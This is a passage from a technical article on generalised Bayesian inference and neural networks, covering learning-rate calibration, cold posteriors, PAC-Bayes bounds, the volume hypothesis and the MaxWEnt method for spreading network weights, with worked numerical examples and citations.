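For losses that fail, McAlinn and Takanashi interpret the distribution as a randomised decision rule, a recipe for drawing a hypothesis, and the reference measure as a default rule instead of a prior belief. They derive the entropy penalty from a requirement that independent subproblems have independent solutions. This requirement is close to Shore and Johnson's system independence axiom, so Uffink's objection to that axiom applies here too. They also point out that $Z$ can no longer be interpreted as evidence for a model. For the four hypotheses A to D at λ = 0.1, adding 0.1 to every training risk leaves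 the probabilities unchanged but reduces $Z$ from 1.03 to 0.38.

### Choosing the temperature

A wrong likelihood can make $T = 1$ a poor choice even for a user who has a probability model. Suppose a learner estimates a company's average fare from 100 trips, using a model in which fares have a standard deviation of 1 euro, when the true standard deviation is 2. With a flat prior, the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1 euros, but the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.2 across samples. A nominal 95% interval then contains the true average only 67% of the time. At $T = 4$ the posterior is twice as wide, and the interval contains the true average 95% of the time. The best learning rate, $1/T$, in this example is the assumed variance divided by the true one, as Wu and Martin (2020) explain in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*.

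The true variance is unknown in practice, so the learner must estimate η from data. Information matching chooses η so that the width of the distribution matches the estimated sampling variation of the best-fitting hypothesis. With one parameter, that gives η = $J/I$, where $J$ is the curvature of the risk at its minimum and $I$ is the variance of the loss gradient across examples. In the fare example $J = 1$ and $I = 4$, so η = 1/4. With several parameters, a single η cannot correct the width in every direction, and rules for choosing η differ in the compromise they use.

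Coverage calibration, which Nicholas Syring and Ryan Martin proposed in 2019, is more direct. The learner resamples the original data with replacement many times and computes a 95% region from each new data set. It then adjusts η until about 95% of the regions contain the original estimate.

SafeBayes, by Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen (2017), addresses a different failure, in which the posterior of a misspecified model may never concentrate on the best hypothesis. Suppose a coin is fair but the model allows only a 20% or an 80% chance of heads. Either hypothesis alone has an expected log loss of 0.916, while the average of their predictions is exactly right and has a loss of 0.693. So a posterior can predict well by staying spread over poor hypotheses. SafeBayes scores each observation with a tempered posterior based on the earlier observations. It averages the losses of the individual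 hypotheses, not their predictions, so spreading the posterior does not hide their errors. It then picks the η between 0 and 1 with the lowest total loss.

Wu and Martin compared these methods on simulated regressions with four coefficients. In their hardest setting, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, 0.1 or 1, depending on the first input, while the model assumed a constant standard deviation. The table shows how often a nominal 95% region contained the true coefficients across 1,000 data sets.

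| Method | Average η, n = 100 | Coverage, n = 100 | Coverage, n = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage calibration | 0.54 | 98% | 95% |
| SafeBayes | 0.75 | 87% | 84% |
| Matching information gain (Holmes and Walker) | 0.94 | 80% | 81% |
| Matching Fisher information (Lyddon and colleagues) | 2.45 | 38% | 69% |

Because η mainly changes the width of the distribution, the methods hardly differed in the accuracy of their point estimates, and changing η cannot correct a distribution centred in the wrong place. When Wu and Martin estimated a clinical threshold from a badly wrong logistic model, all four methods covered it less than 30% of the time with 400 patients. They then replaced the likelihood with the misclassification loss that defines the threshold. In the same setting, coverage calibration then covered the threshold 96% of the time and SafeBayes 62%.

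Onizuka (2026), in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, proposes two information-matching rules that need no repeated sampling. In a similar regression with 100 examples and milder variation in the noise, both covered the coefficients 92% of the time, against 45% for matching Fisher information and 81% for a Bayesian model with Gaussian noise. Fisher matching reached 89% in Wu and Martin's version of that setting, but they used a likelihood with its own noise parameter, whereas Onizuka used plain squared error. A rule's coverage with one loss is therefore a poor guide to its coverage with another.

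The new rules are also faster than coverage calibration. They took under 0.2 seconds on data about 88 house sales, compared with 132 seconds, and under 2 seconds on the publication records of 915 biochemists, compared with 1,549. Sugasawa's (2026) *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* speeds up coverage calibration itself. The method samples the posterior once, then imitates new data sets by giving the examples random weights and recomputing how much each existing draw should count. It samples again only when too few draws account for most of the draws' total weight. Sugasawa gives a heuristic justification but no formal guarantee of coverage for the η the method selects.

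The choice of learning rate matters even after calibration. *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) tests a calibrated learning rate multiplied by factors from 1/4 to 4. Smaller values gave wide, conservative intervals, and larger ones gave intervals that missed the true value far too often.

Another option is to choose $T$ by how well the distribution predicts held-out data. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Lee, Liu and Nicholls, 2025) distinguishes scoring the held-out examples one at a time, which favours good predictions, from scoring them jointly, which favours a distribution that covers the best parameter value. It cites a 2025 result by McLatchie and colleagues that predictions become insensitive to the learning rate as the training set grows. For example, after 1,400 heads in 2,000 tosses of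 the coin, the probability of heads on the next toss is 70.0% at $T = 0.1$ and $T = 1$, and 69.8% at $T = 10$. Held-out tosses therefore barely distinguish the three values of $T$, although the standard deviation of θ rises from 0.003 to 0.032.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the spread of a network's weights to show uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. De Mathelin and colleagues give an example of four methods with similar validation likelihoods on familiar data but very different uncertainty elsewhere. Coverage calibration is also hard to apply to networks. Many settings of the weights fit equally well, so there is no single true value for a region to cover, and refitting a large network to hundreds of resampled data sets takes a lot of computation. A user could calibrate intervals for predictions instead, but only at inputs where the data determine the answer. A bound on the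 error on new data can also suggest a value of λ.

### Cold posteriors

In the fare example the right temperature was above 1. In 2020, Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported the opposite for neural networks. Their Bayesian neural networks predicted worse at $T = 1$ than a single network trained in the ordinary way, and better when $T$ was well below 1. They called these low-temperature distributions cold posteriors. The finding was awkward for Bayesian deep learning, because a cold posterior counts every training example several times.

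One explanation, proposed by Laurence Aitchison in 2021, is that the likelihood is wrong in the other direction, because benchmark labels are cleaner than the model assumes. If a data set keeps an image only when three labellers agree, and each independently gives the label with probability $p$, the likelihood for that image is $p^3$ instead of $p$. Using $p^3$ has the same effect on the kept images as setting $T = 1/3$, although the discarded images also carry some information. Similarly, if the model in the fare example assumed a standard deviation of 1 euro and the real one were 0.5, the best temperature would be 1/4.

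A second explanation is data augmentation. Training on cropped and flipped copies of each image makes it unclear how many examples the likelihood should count. Pavel Izmailov and colleagues (2021) sampled network posteriors with a much more exact and compute-intensive method and found that, without augmentation, the networks did not need a low temperature. The third explanation is the usual zero-centred Gaussian prior on weights. De Mathelin and colleagues cite Wenzel's description of this prior as "unintentionally informative", and a low temperature reduces its influence.

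Lorenzo Noci and colleagues tested all three in 2021 and found that artificial curation, augmentation or a poor prior could each produce the effect on its own. They concluded that a cold posterior in practice is unlikely to have a single cause or a simple fix. The effect is therefore weak evidence against Bayes' rule, since in each explanation it comes from an assumption that the user supplied. But $T = 1$ is also not a safe default for a network whose likelihood and prior were chosen by convention.

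### Conditioning as an entropy update

Jaynes used maximum entropy to set a prior and Bayes' theorem to update it, as if they were two separate rules. P. M. Williams showed in 1980 that conditioning is itself an entropy update, and Giffin, working with Ariel Caticha, gave a more explicit derivation. It starts from the joint distribution $P_{\text{old}}(x, w)$ over possible data and hypotheses, which combines the prior and the likelihood. The relative entropy of a new joint distribution $P$ with respect to the old one splits into two parts:

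$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{old}}(x)\big) + \sum_x P(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(w \mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{old}}(w \mid x)\big).$$

Observing the data $x'$ is a constraint that puts all the probability on $x = x'$. This fixes the first part at $-\log P_{\text{old}}(x')$. The second part reaches its minimum of zero only if $P(w \mid x') = P_{\text{old}}(w \mid x')$, so the distribution with the least relative entropy is the Bayesian posterior. This agreement with Bayes' rule holds when the constraint is an observation, not when it is a reported average like those in Friedman and Shimony's die example.

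For example, suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 80% of the time, and it lands heads. The old joint distribution gives 0.25 to "fair and heads" and 0.40 to "biased and heads". Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 38.5% and 61.5%, with a relative entropy to the old joint distribution of $-\log 0.65 = 0.431$ nats. Leaving the two coins at 50% each would also fit the observation, but the relative entropy would be higher, at 0.458 nats.

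This derivation has no trade-off parameter, because the likelihood is already part of the reference distribution. Deriving the Gibbs distribution from a limit on average training risk leaves λ free. For the coin with 14 heads in 20 tosses, a uniform reference and a limit of τ = 0.634 on the average log loss give λ = 0.05 and exactly the Bayesian posterior. But the maximum entropy principle doesn't determine this limit, and the learner could find it only by computing the posterior first. The reason to choose λ = 1/n therefore comes from the probability model for the data. A learner who doesn't trust such a model has no reason, from entropy alone, to prefer that value.

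Generalised Bayes can update on information that Jaynes excluded. Bissiri and colleagues consider an expert who says that a quantity θ is close to 0. That remark is not testable in Jaynes's sense, but the learner can represent it by a loss such as $w\theta^2$, with weight $w > 0$. If the prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, a weight of 0.5 halves the variance. The remark does not determine the weight, so the learner has to choose it.

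### Doubts about maximum entropy priors

The result about conditioning makes maximum entropy consistent with Bayesian updating, but it does not support using the principle to choose the prior. In his 2003 textbook on information theory, the physicist David MacKay found the method's results interesting but did not recommend it for assigning priors. He was more critical of using it to infer a die's probabilities from the average of its throws, because he thought an inference problem calls for Bayes' theorem, which here requires a prior over dice and a likelihood for the throws.

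Andrew Gelman, Daniel Simpson and Michael Betancourt (2017) raised a different objection to maximum entropy and other default priors. They argued that a prior often makes sense only together with the likelihood, because the same distribution can be harmless in one model and extreme in another. Suppose a learner who knows nothing about a coin gives its log-odds of heads a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. The maximum entropy distribution is then a Gaussian, which looks vague on the log-odds axis but gives a 65% probability to coins that land on the same side more than 99% of the time. After three heads in three tosses, this learner is about 73% sure that the coin lands heads more than 99% of the time, compared with 4% for a learner with a uniform prior on θ. After 14 heads and 6 tails, the two would nearly agree.

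A follower of Jaynes could answer that the standard deviation of 10 was a guess that the calculation wrongly treated as information. This is fair, but it also removes the basis for the prior, because few people know the variance of a log-odds or a network's weight before seeing any data.

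## When low training risk carries over to new data

The Gibbs distribution keeps the average training risk low, but a learner needs a low average true risk. PAC-Bayes bounds limit the difference between the two. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and "Bayes" refers to a reference distribution that the learner fixes before seeing the data, as a Bayesian fixes a prior. The bounds hold even if the reference describes the problem badly, but they are then weak.

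### Catoni's bound

Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, traces the subject to John Shawe-Taylor, Robert Williamson and David McAllester in the late 1990s, and starts with a simple bound that is essentially Olivier Catoni's. Let $R(w)$ be the true risk of hypothesis $w$. Suppose that every loss lies between 0 and 1, that the $n$ training examples are independent draws from one source, and that the learner fixed both λ and a reference probability distribution $m$ in advance. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training data,

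$$E_q[R] \le E_q[L] + \lambda\Big(\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m) + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\Big) + \frac{1}{8\lambda n}$$

for every distribution $q$ at once. (Alquier's own λ is the reciprocal of this one.) Because the inequality covers all distributions simultaneously, the learner can pick $q$ after looking at the data.

With 10,000 examples, a relative entropy of 10 nats, δ = 0.05 (so log(1/δ) ≈ 3.0) and λ = 0.001, the middle term is 0.0130 and the last term is 0.0125. The average true risk is then, with 95% confidence, at most 0.0255 above the average training risk.

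The proof starts from a single hypothesis. Its training risk is an average of $n$ independent losses, so it is rarely far below the true risk. Hoeffding's inequality makes this precise:

$$E_S\big[e^{(R(w)-L(w))/\lambda}\big] \le e^{1/(8\lambda^2 n)},$$

where $E_S$ averages over possible training sets. Now average both sides over hypotheses drawn from $m$ and swap the order of the two averages, which works only because $m$ doesn't depend on the data. The identity that proved the Gibbs distribution optimal also implies that, for any function $h$ of the weights and any $q$,

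$$\log E_m[e^{h}] \ge E_q[h] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m).$$

With $h = (R-L)/\lambda$, the largest value of $\exp(E_q[R-L]/\lambda - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m))$ over all $q$ is therefore at most $e^{1/(8\lambda^2n)}$ on average. A positive quantity exceeds $1/\delta$ times its average with probability at most $\delta$. Taking logarithms and multiplying by $\lambda$ gives the bound.

Only two terms of the bound depend on $q$, and their sum, $E_q[L] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$, is the penalised objective. The Gibbs distribution therefore minimises the bound, and its guarantee is

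$$E_{q^*}[R] \le -\lambda\log Z + \lambda\log\frac{1}{\delta} + \frac{1}{8\lambda n}.$$

The Gibbs distribution has the best guarantee of this kind, which is a reason to use it even if one rejects Jaynes's maximum entropy principle.

### Which λ the guarantee favours

For a given relative entropy, the bound is tightest at $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{8n(\mathrm{KL} + \log(1/\delta))}$, which is 0.00098 in the example and corresponds to a temperature $T = \lambda n$ of about 10. At $T = 1$, the last term of the bound is 1/8 however many examples there are, so the bound cannot guarantee a gap below 0.125.

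That failure comes from the bound and not from the distribution. Hoeffding's inequality allows for losses that vary as much as losses between 0 and 1 can, whereas the losses of a good predictor are nearly all close to zero. Catoni also proved a sharper version, which Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, restate:

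$$E_q[R] \le \frac{1 - e^{-B/(\lambda n)}}{1 - e^{-1/(\lambda n)}}, \qquad B = E_q[L] + \lambda\Big(\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m) + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\Big).$$

The right-hand side rises with $B$, so the Gibbs distribution is again the unique minimiser. The table compares the two versions for an average training risk of 0.02, with everything else as before.

| λ | T | Simple bound on true risk | Sharper bound |
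|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.146 | 0.033 |
| 0.0003 | 3 | 0.066 | 0.028 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.045 | 0.035 |
| 0.003 | 30 | 0.063 | 0.060 |

The table holds the relative entropy at 10 nats, although for a real Gibbs distribution it rises as λ falls.

The learner can't simply insert the best λ, because the relative entropy depends on the data. It can instead fix ten values in advance, each twice the previous one, apply the bound to each with δ/10, and use the lowest result. This adds log 10 = 2.3 nats and raises the gap of 0.0255 to at most 0.030. McAllester's bound of 1999 has no λ at all. In the form that Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, quote, the gap is at most

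$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m) + \log(1/\delta) + \tfrac{5}{2}\log n + 8}{2n-1}},$$

or 0.047 in the example. Alquier warns that a λ chosen by minimising a loose bound is unlikely to work well in practice, because λ changes the Gibbs distribution itself as well as the guarantee.

### Entropy as part of the guarantee

If $m$ is uniform on a bounded set of weights with volume $V$, its density is $1/V$ and $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m) = \log V - H(q)$. Catoni's bound becomes

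$$E_q[R] \le E_q[L] - \lambda H(q) + \lambda\Big(\log V + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\Big) + \frac{1}{8\lambda n}.$$

The first two terms are the maximum entropy objective, and the rest don't depend on $q$. Each additional nat of weight entropy lowers the upper bound on true risk by $\lambda$ if the average training risk stays the same.

Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, each between −1 and 1, and the data determine 100 of them to within ±0.01 while the other 900 don't affect the training risk. A distribution that spreads the 900 over their whole range has a relative entropy of 100 × log 100 = 461 nats. Confining all 1,000 weights to intervals of ±0.01 gives the same training risk but a relative entropy of 4,605 nats. With 10,000 examples and the best λ for each distribution, the gap is at most 0.15 for the first and 0.48 for the second.

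A larger box weakens the guarantee. If the weights may range from −10 to 10, each of the 100 determined weights contributes 6.9 nats instead of 4.6, and the first gap rises to 0.19. As the range grows without limit, so does this contribution, and the guarantee disappears. For 1,000 independent Gaussian weights with standard deviation 1, the relative entropy with respect to the unbounded uniform measure is −1,419 nats. At λ = 0.001 the formula would then put the true risk more than 1 below the training risk, which is impossible because both lie between 0 and 1. The proof fails here because it averages over $m$, and that average is infinite when $m$ has infinite total mass.

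For large networks, it is hard to find a reference that makes the relative entropy small compared with $n$. Dziugaite and Roy did so in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017), which Alquier calls a milestone. A nonvacuous bound is below the trivial limit of 1. Like an entropy term, their penalty favours large regions of good weights, but it also favours regions near the network's initial weights. A uniform reference does not favour weights near the initial ones, and every weight that the data determine adds its full contribution to the relative entropy.

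### The exact gap of the Gibbs distribution

A bound can be far from the truth, but for the Gibbs distribution an exact formula exists. Aminian, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Gibbs Algorithm with Symmetrized KL information*, proved that, averaged over training sets $S$,

$$E[R] - E[L] = \lambda\, I_{\mathrm{SKL}}(w; S).$$

The quantity $I_{\mathrm{SKL}}$ measures how strongly the drawn weights depend on the training set. It is the relative entropy between the joint distribution of $(w, S)$ and the product of their marginals, plus the relative entropy with the two distributions swapped.

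The proof starts from the logarithm of the Gibbs density, which is a term in $w$, minus $L/\lambda$, minus a term in $S$. $I_{\mathrm{SKL}}$ is the average of this logarithm when $w$ came from $S$, minus its average when $w$ came from an unrelated training set. The terms in $w$ alone and in $S$ alone cancel. The risk of $w$ on unrelated data is on average its true risk, so what remains is $1/\lambda$ times the average difference between the true risk of $w$ and its training risk.

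Suppose a learner estimates an average taxi fare from 100 trips, using squared loss and a flat reference, and fares have a variance of 1.5. The Gibbs distribution is a Gaussian around the sample mean with variance λ/2. Averaged over samples, its training risk is 1.485 + λ/2 and its true risk is 1.515 + λ/2, so the gap is 0.03 at every λ. A larger λ weakens the dependence on the data, but the factor λ in the gap formula exactly cancels this reduction. If the reference is a Gaussian with variance 1, the gap is 0.03/(1 + λ/2), which is 0.015 at λ = 2 and approaches zero as λ grows. In that limit the learner ignores the data, so a small gap does not imply a small true risk.

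Perlaza and colleagues extended the formula to references of infinite total mass, like the flat one here, for which Catoni's bound gives no guarantee. However, the formula depends on the distribution the data came from, so nobody can compute it from a single training set. *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm* (2022) computes it for estimating a mean with a Gaussian reference, but for most networks it remains a theoretical description.

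### An effective number of weights

In an ordinary statistical model with $b$ weights, the relative entropy of the Gibbs distribution grows like $(b/2)\log n$. At that rate, a network with a million weights and 10,000 examples would have no useful guarantee. This estimate is too high when many directions in weight space leave the predictions unchanged. For such models, singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed with tools from algebraic geometry, replaces $b/2$ with a smaller number.

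The real log canonical threshold, κ, describes how fast the set of good hypotheses shrinks as the standard for "good" tightens. A hypothesis is good if its true risk is within ε of the best hypothesis's risk. For small ε, the share of the reference distribution that falls on good hypotheses behaves like $\varepsilon^{\kappa}$, up to a power of log(1/ε). If the risk is a bowl curved in all $b$ directions, the good region has a width proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ in each, so κ = $b/2$. For the two-weight network with risk $(vw-1)^2$, the good region is a band of that width along a curve, so κ is 1/2 instead of the 1 that a bowl in two directions would give. A single weight whose risk rises as the fourth power of its distance from the best value has κ = 1/4.

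Wang and Yang turned this into a bound for a finite sample. At a fixed temperature, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the average excess true risk of the Gibbs distribution is at most a constant divided by $n$, times

$$\kappa\log n + \log\frac{2}{\delta} + C,$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $n$. The main step replaces the usual sum of training risk and relative entropy with one integral over the reference. Roughly, only hypotheses with an excess risk below $1/n$ contribute to it, which is how the share $n^{-\kappa}$, and so $\kappa\log n$, comes in. The theorem requires the variance of the excess loss to shrink in proportion to its mean. In return, the bound falls almost as fast as $1/n$, while Catoni's simple bound falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

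For ReLU networks, κ is at most half the number of weights in the smallest network that computes the true function, regardless of the size of the network in use. If a network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output can compute the function, it has 13 weights including biases, so κ is at most 6.5 even when the network in use has a million weights.

The theorem's constants are large. For squared loss with predictions between −1 and 1 and a noise variance of 1, it covers only temperatures above 18, whereas Bayes' rule corresponds to $T = 2$. The multiplier is smallest at $T = 36$, where it is $144/n$. With κ = 6.5 and δ = 0.05, the limit on excess squared error is then 0.92 for 10,000 examples and 0.013 for a million, leaving out $C$. But $C$ can be large, as in Wang and Yang's treatment of matrix completion, which means filling in a partly observed table as a product of two thin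 matrices. For a 1,000 × 100 table of rank 5 and an inner dimension of 20, κ is 3,450, while half the number of weights is 11,000. At $n$ = 10,000, $\kappa\log n$ is about 32,000, but their estimate of $C$ grows with the square of the inner dimension times the sum of the table's sides, which is 440,000 before a logarithmic factor.

Madhow and Wang's *Deep lifts* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for the stricter version of the maximum entropy problem, where every hypothesis must meet the limit. They draw weights uniformly from a bounded box, keeping only networks that fit every training example to within a tolerance. If a network of width $w$ and depth $d$ could explain the data, then a random fitting network of width $W$ and depth $D$ misses the tolerance on a fraction of about $wdWD/n$ of new inputs, up to constants and logarithms. The larger network can contain the smaller one in a huge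 number of ways, and each copy still works after small changes to its weights, so these copies fill far more volume than the fitting networks that predict badly.

For a true function of width 5 and depth 3 inside a network of width 100 and depth 10, $wdWD$ is 15,000, while the network has roughly 100,000 weights. With two inputs between −1 and 1, weights in the same range and a tolerance of 0.01, the explicit bound exceeds 1 until $n$ reaches about 320,000, even if we set its unspecified constant to 1. Madhow and Wang also let an adversary corrupt a small fraction ε of the labels and obtain an error of order $W\varepsilon$. With a width of 100 and 1% of the labels corrupted, this error is about 1, so the result gives no guarantee.

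### Networks found by random guessing

Experimenters can sample from this strict maximum entropy distribution directly, but slowly, by drawing weights uniformly from a box until a network makes no training errors. If a fraction $p$ of the settings fits, the relative entropy to the box is log(1/$p$), or 13.8 nats when one setting in a million fits. The average of $p$ over all $2^n$ ways to label $n$ examples with two classes is exactly $2^{-n}$. For labels with no pattern, the relative entropy is therefore typically at least 0.69 nats per example, which keeps Catoni's simple bound above the 50% error of a coin toss for any $n$. A useful guarantee requires $p$ to be much larger than it is for random labels.

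In 2023 Chiang, Ni and colleagues reported in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* that, on small training sets, networks found by this "guess and check" method, and by another search without gradients, had test accuracy comparable to networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Their explanation, which became known as the volume hypothesis, is that among weights that fit the training data, those that predict well occupy much more volume than those that predict badly, so the training algorithm matters little.

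Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in the earlier comparison of SGD with random guessing. They collected 2,000 small convolutional networks that fitted 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With initial weights drawn from −1 to 1, as in the earlier study, SGD reached 83.6% test accuracy and random guessing 82.8%. But weights that large produce a very low loss as soon as the network fits the data, so the gradients vanish and SGD stops early. With a standard initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of guessing didn't change, because rescaling a layer doesn't change which class a ReLU network picks. So a typical network that fitted the training images did clearly worse on new data than one trained with SGD, though still far better than chance.

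*Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes the success of guessing to the architecture. Most random settings of an ordinary network's weights compute simple functions, and a simple function that fits the data tends to predict well. The result held when the loss function was changed, but not when the architecture was replaced with one designed to have no preference for simple functions. How well the maximum entropy distribution predicts therefore depends on whether that preference suits the task.

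### Measurements of volume

Guessing weights becomes infeasible beyond a few dozen examples. The Wang–Landau algorithm, from physics, can estimate quantities that vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude. It takes a random walk through weight space, keeps a running estimate of how many weight settings have each accuracy, and steers away from accuracies it has already counted often. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, used it on small networks that separate two-dimensional spirals. Among weight settings with zero training error, the most common test accuracy was very high, and it was higher in deeper networks.

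In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) set out to reconcile Peleg and Hein's result with work by Yang and colleagues, who found that with larger training sets, the most common kind of network that fits the data often predicts as well as SGD's networks or better. They counted weight settings by training and test accuracy in networks of 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each +1 or −1. The table gives the results for their base network. "Random" is the test accuracy of the most common kind of network with no training errors.

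| Data | Training images | Random | Gradient descent | Gap (points) | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

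Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as data accumulate, which would explain why the earlier studies disagreed. But the error ratios in the last column, calculated from their accuracies, fell only on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. Extrapolating to ordinary training sets is also risky, because the largest set had 600 images and took 645 hours. These accuracies are for single networks, and the averaged prediction of many draws can be much more accurate.

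The effects of network size are also inconsistent, so these results don't support a general rule about architecture. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, guessing did not improve with width and became less accurate with depth. In Pakman and colleagues' counts, wider networks consistently did better, while depth had mixed effects. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that for matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network, guessing gets worse with width and better with depth.

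Another approach is to measure the low-loss region around a single trained network. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, moved a trained network's weights in 500 random directions and recorded how far they could go in each before the training loss passed a threshold, usually 0.1. Networks trained on extra images with wrong labels had much smaller regions, even when the mislabeled images added only about 3% to the training set. This agrees with the volume hypothesis, since the weights that fit the data but predicted badly occupied less volume.

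Correctly labelled data gave the opposite pattern. On the loss computed from 60 MNIST images, a network trained on those 60 sat in a much larger region than one trained on all 60,000, but its test accuracy was about 67.5%, compared with 97.7% for the other. A learner that had only the 60 images and maximised weight entropy would favour the worse region. This is consistent with the bounds. With 60 examples, even a relative entropy of 10 nats allows a gap of 0.33, and a real network's relative entropy would be far higher, making the bound too loose to guarantee anything. Higher entropy improves the guarantee for a given training risk, but the wider of two regions can still predict worse.

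The volume estimates are rough. In a network with 10,000 weights, a direction that extends 1% further than another contributes about $10^{43}$ times as much to the estimate, so a few of the randomly sampled directions determine the result. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) argues that this method greatly underestimates volume and proposes a way to sample the long directions more often.

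The total volume of networks at a given accuracy may also consist of many small regions, so it can be large even when the region around any one network is small. On arithmetic with remainders, Fan and colleagues found that the region around a network shrank steadily during long training while its test accuracy rose sharply. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) studied the same kind of task by sampling networks from the most numerous kind of solution. After these networks had memorised new, noisy data, they kept about 95% test accuracy on the original task, compared with about 75% for networks trained with AdamW, a standard gradient method. The two findings are compatible if the good solutions are each narrow but there are very many of them.

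## How MaxWEnt spreads a network's weights

Drawing random weights until a large network fits its data is infeasible, so MaxWEnt starts from a trained network and spreads a distribution over weights around it. De Mathelin and colleagues want this distribution to represent all the weight settings consistent with the data, so that networks with these weights disagree visibly when an input is unfamiliar.

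"Maximum Weight Entropy" argues that existing methods sample only a narrow part of the set of networks that fit the training data. Deep ensembles train several networks from different random starts, and Bayesian neural networks learn a distribution over weights. Both usually start from small weights and penalise large ones, which excludes networks that fit equally well with large weights. Users then choose settings by validation loss, which favours narrow distributions because it measures performance only on familiar data.

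Following Jaynes, De Mathelin and colleagues recommend choosing the distribution with higher entropy when two have the same average training risk. They also use entropy to choose the family of distributions, preferring one that can spread further at the same risk. They don't argue that maximum entropy is the best way to choose a prior, and they recommend the method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, not for improving accuracy.

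### The procedure

The basic version, which they call the scaling parameterisation, has five steps.

1. Train a network in the ordinary way and freeze its weights $\bar w$.
2. Give every weight $w_k$ its own scale $\phi_k$, starting close to zero.
3. For each small batch of training examples, draw a random number $z_k$ for every weight, with mean 0 and variance 1, and run the network with weights $w_k = \bar w_k + \phi_k z_k$.
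4. Adjust the scales by gradient descent to lower the loss on the batch minus λ times the entropy, and repeat from step 3.
5. To predict, draw many sets of $z$, run the network once with each, and measure how much the outputs differ.

The derivative of the loss with respect to $\phi_k$ is $z_k$ times the derivative with respect to $w_k$, which training software already computes. If a weight affects the training loss, moving it away from its best value raises the loss, so on average gradient descent shrinks its scale $\phi_k$. If a weight has no effect on the training loss, only the entropy term acts on it, and its scale grows. One draw of $z$ per batch is enough in practice.

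The entropy has a simple formula. Multiplying a variable by $\phi_k$ adds $\log\phi_k$ to its entropy, so

$$H = \sum_k \log \phi_k + \text{constant} = \tfrac12\sum_k \log\phi_k^2 + \text{constant},$$

whether $z$ is Gaussian or uniform. The uniform version draws $z_k$ between $-\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt3$, so no weight can move more than 1.73 scales from its centre. Its entropy is 0.18 nats per weight lower than that of a Gaussian with the same variance.

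The group's earlier method, DARE, pushed the weights of an ensemble outwards while keeping the loss below a threshold. It worked only with squared error and a linear output, and it could have numerical problems when the weights became too large. MaxWEnt spreads the weights symmetrically around a fixed centre, which makes training more stable and allows classification. The Python package *MaxWEnt*, available on PyPI, supports TensorFlow and PyTorch. *Weight Entropy-Maximised Evidential Metamodel for Post Hoc Uncertainty* (Bala, Ganatra and Sethi, 2026) applies the idea to a second model that estimates a base network's uncertainty without changing that network.

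### The linear case

For linear regression with squared loss, we can solve for the scales exactly. Let $x_{ik}$ be feature $k$ of example $i$, and let $a_k^2$ be the average of $x_{ik}^2$ over the training examples, so $a_k$ measures the typical size of the feature. The noise has mean zero and is independent across weights, so all the cross terms in the squared error average out:

$$E_q[L] = L(\bar w) + \sum_k a_k^2\phi_k^2 .$$

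De Mathelin and colleagues minimise this minus a coefficient times $\sum_k \log\phi_k^2$. They call the coefficient λ, but $\sum_k\log\phi_k^2$ is twice the entropy, so their coefficient is half of the λ in $E_q[L] - \lambda H(q)$. We write $\lambda_M$ for theirs, with $\lambda = 2\lambda_M$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\phi_k^2$ to zero gives $a_k^2 - \lambda_M/\phi_k^2 = 0$, so

$$\phi_k^2 = \frac{\lambda_M}{a_k^2} = \frac{\lambda}{2a_k^2}.$$

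This is the variance the Gibbs distribution had in the quadratic example, and again each weight adds λ/2 to the average training risk. We can also see the problem as finding the largest box of weights that adds no more than a fixed amount of risk. The box is widest along the weights whose features are small, because changing those weights adds little risk.

In the linear case, the labels appear only in $L(\bar w)$, which doesn't depend on the scales. Replacing all the labels with random numbers would therefore leave the optimal scales unchanged. The spread depends on the training inputs, not on how well the network fits their labels.

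### Hidden layers

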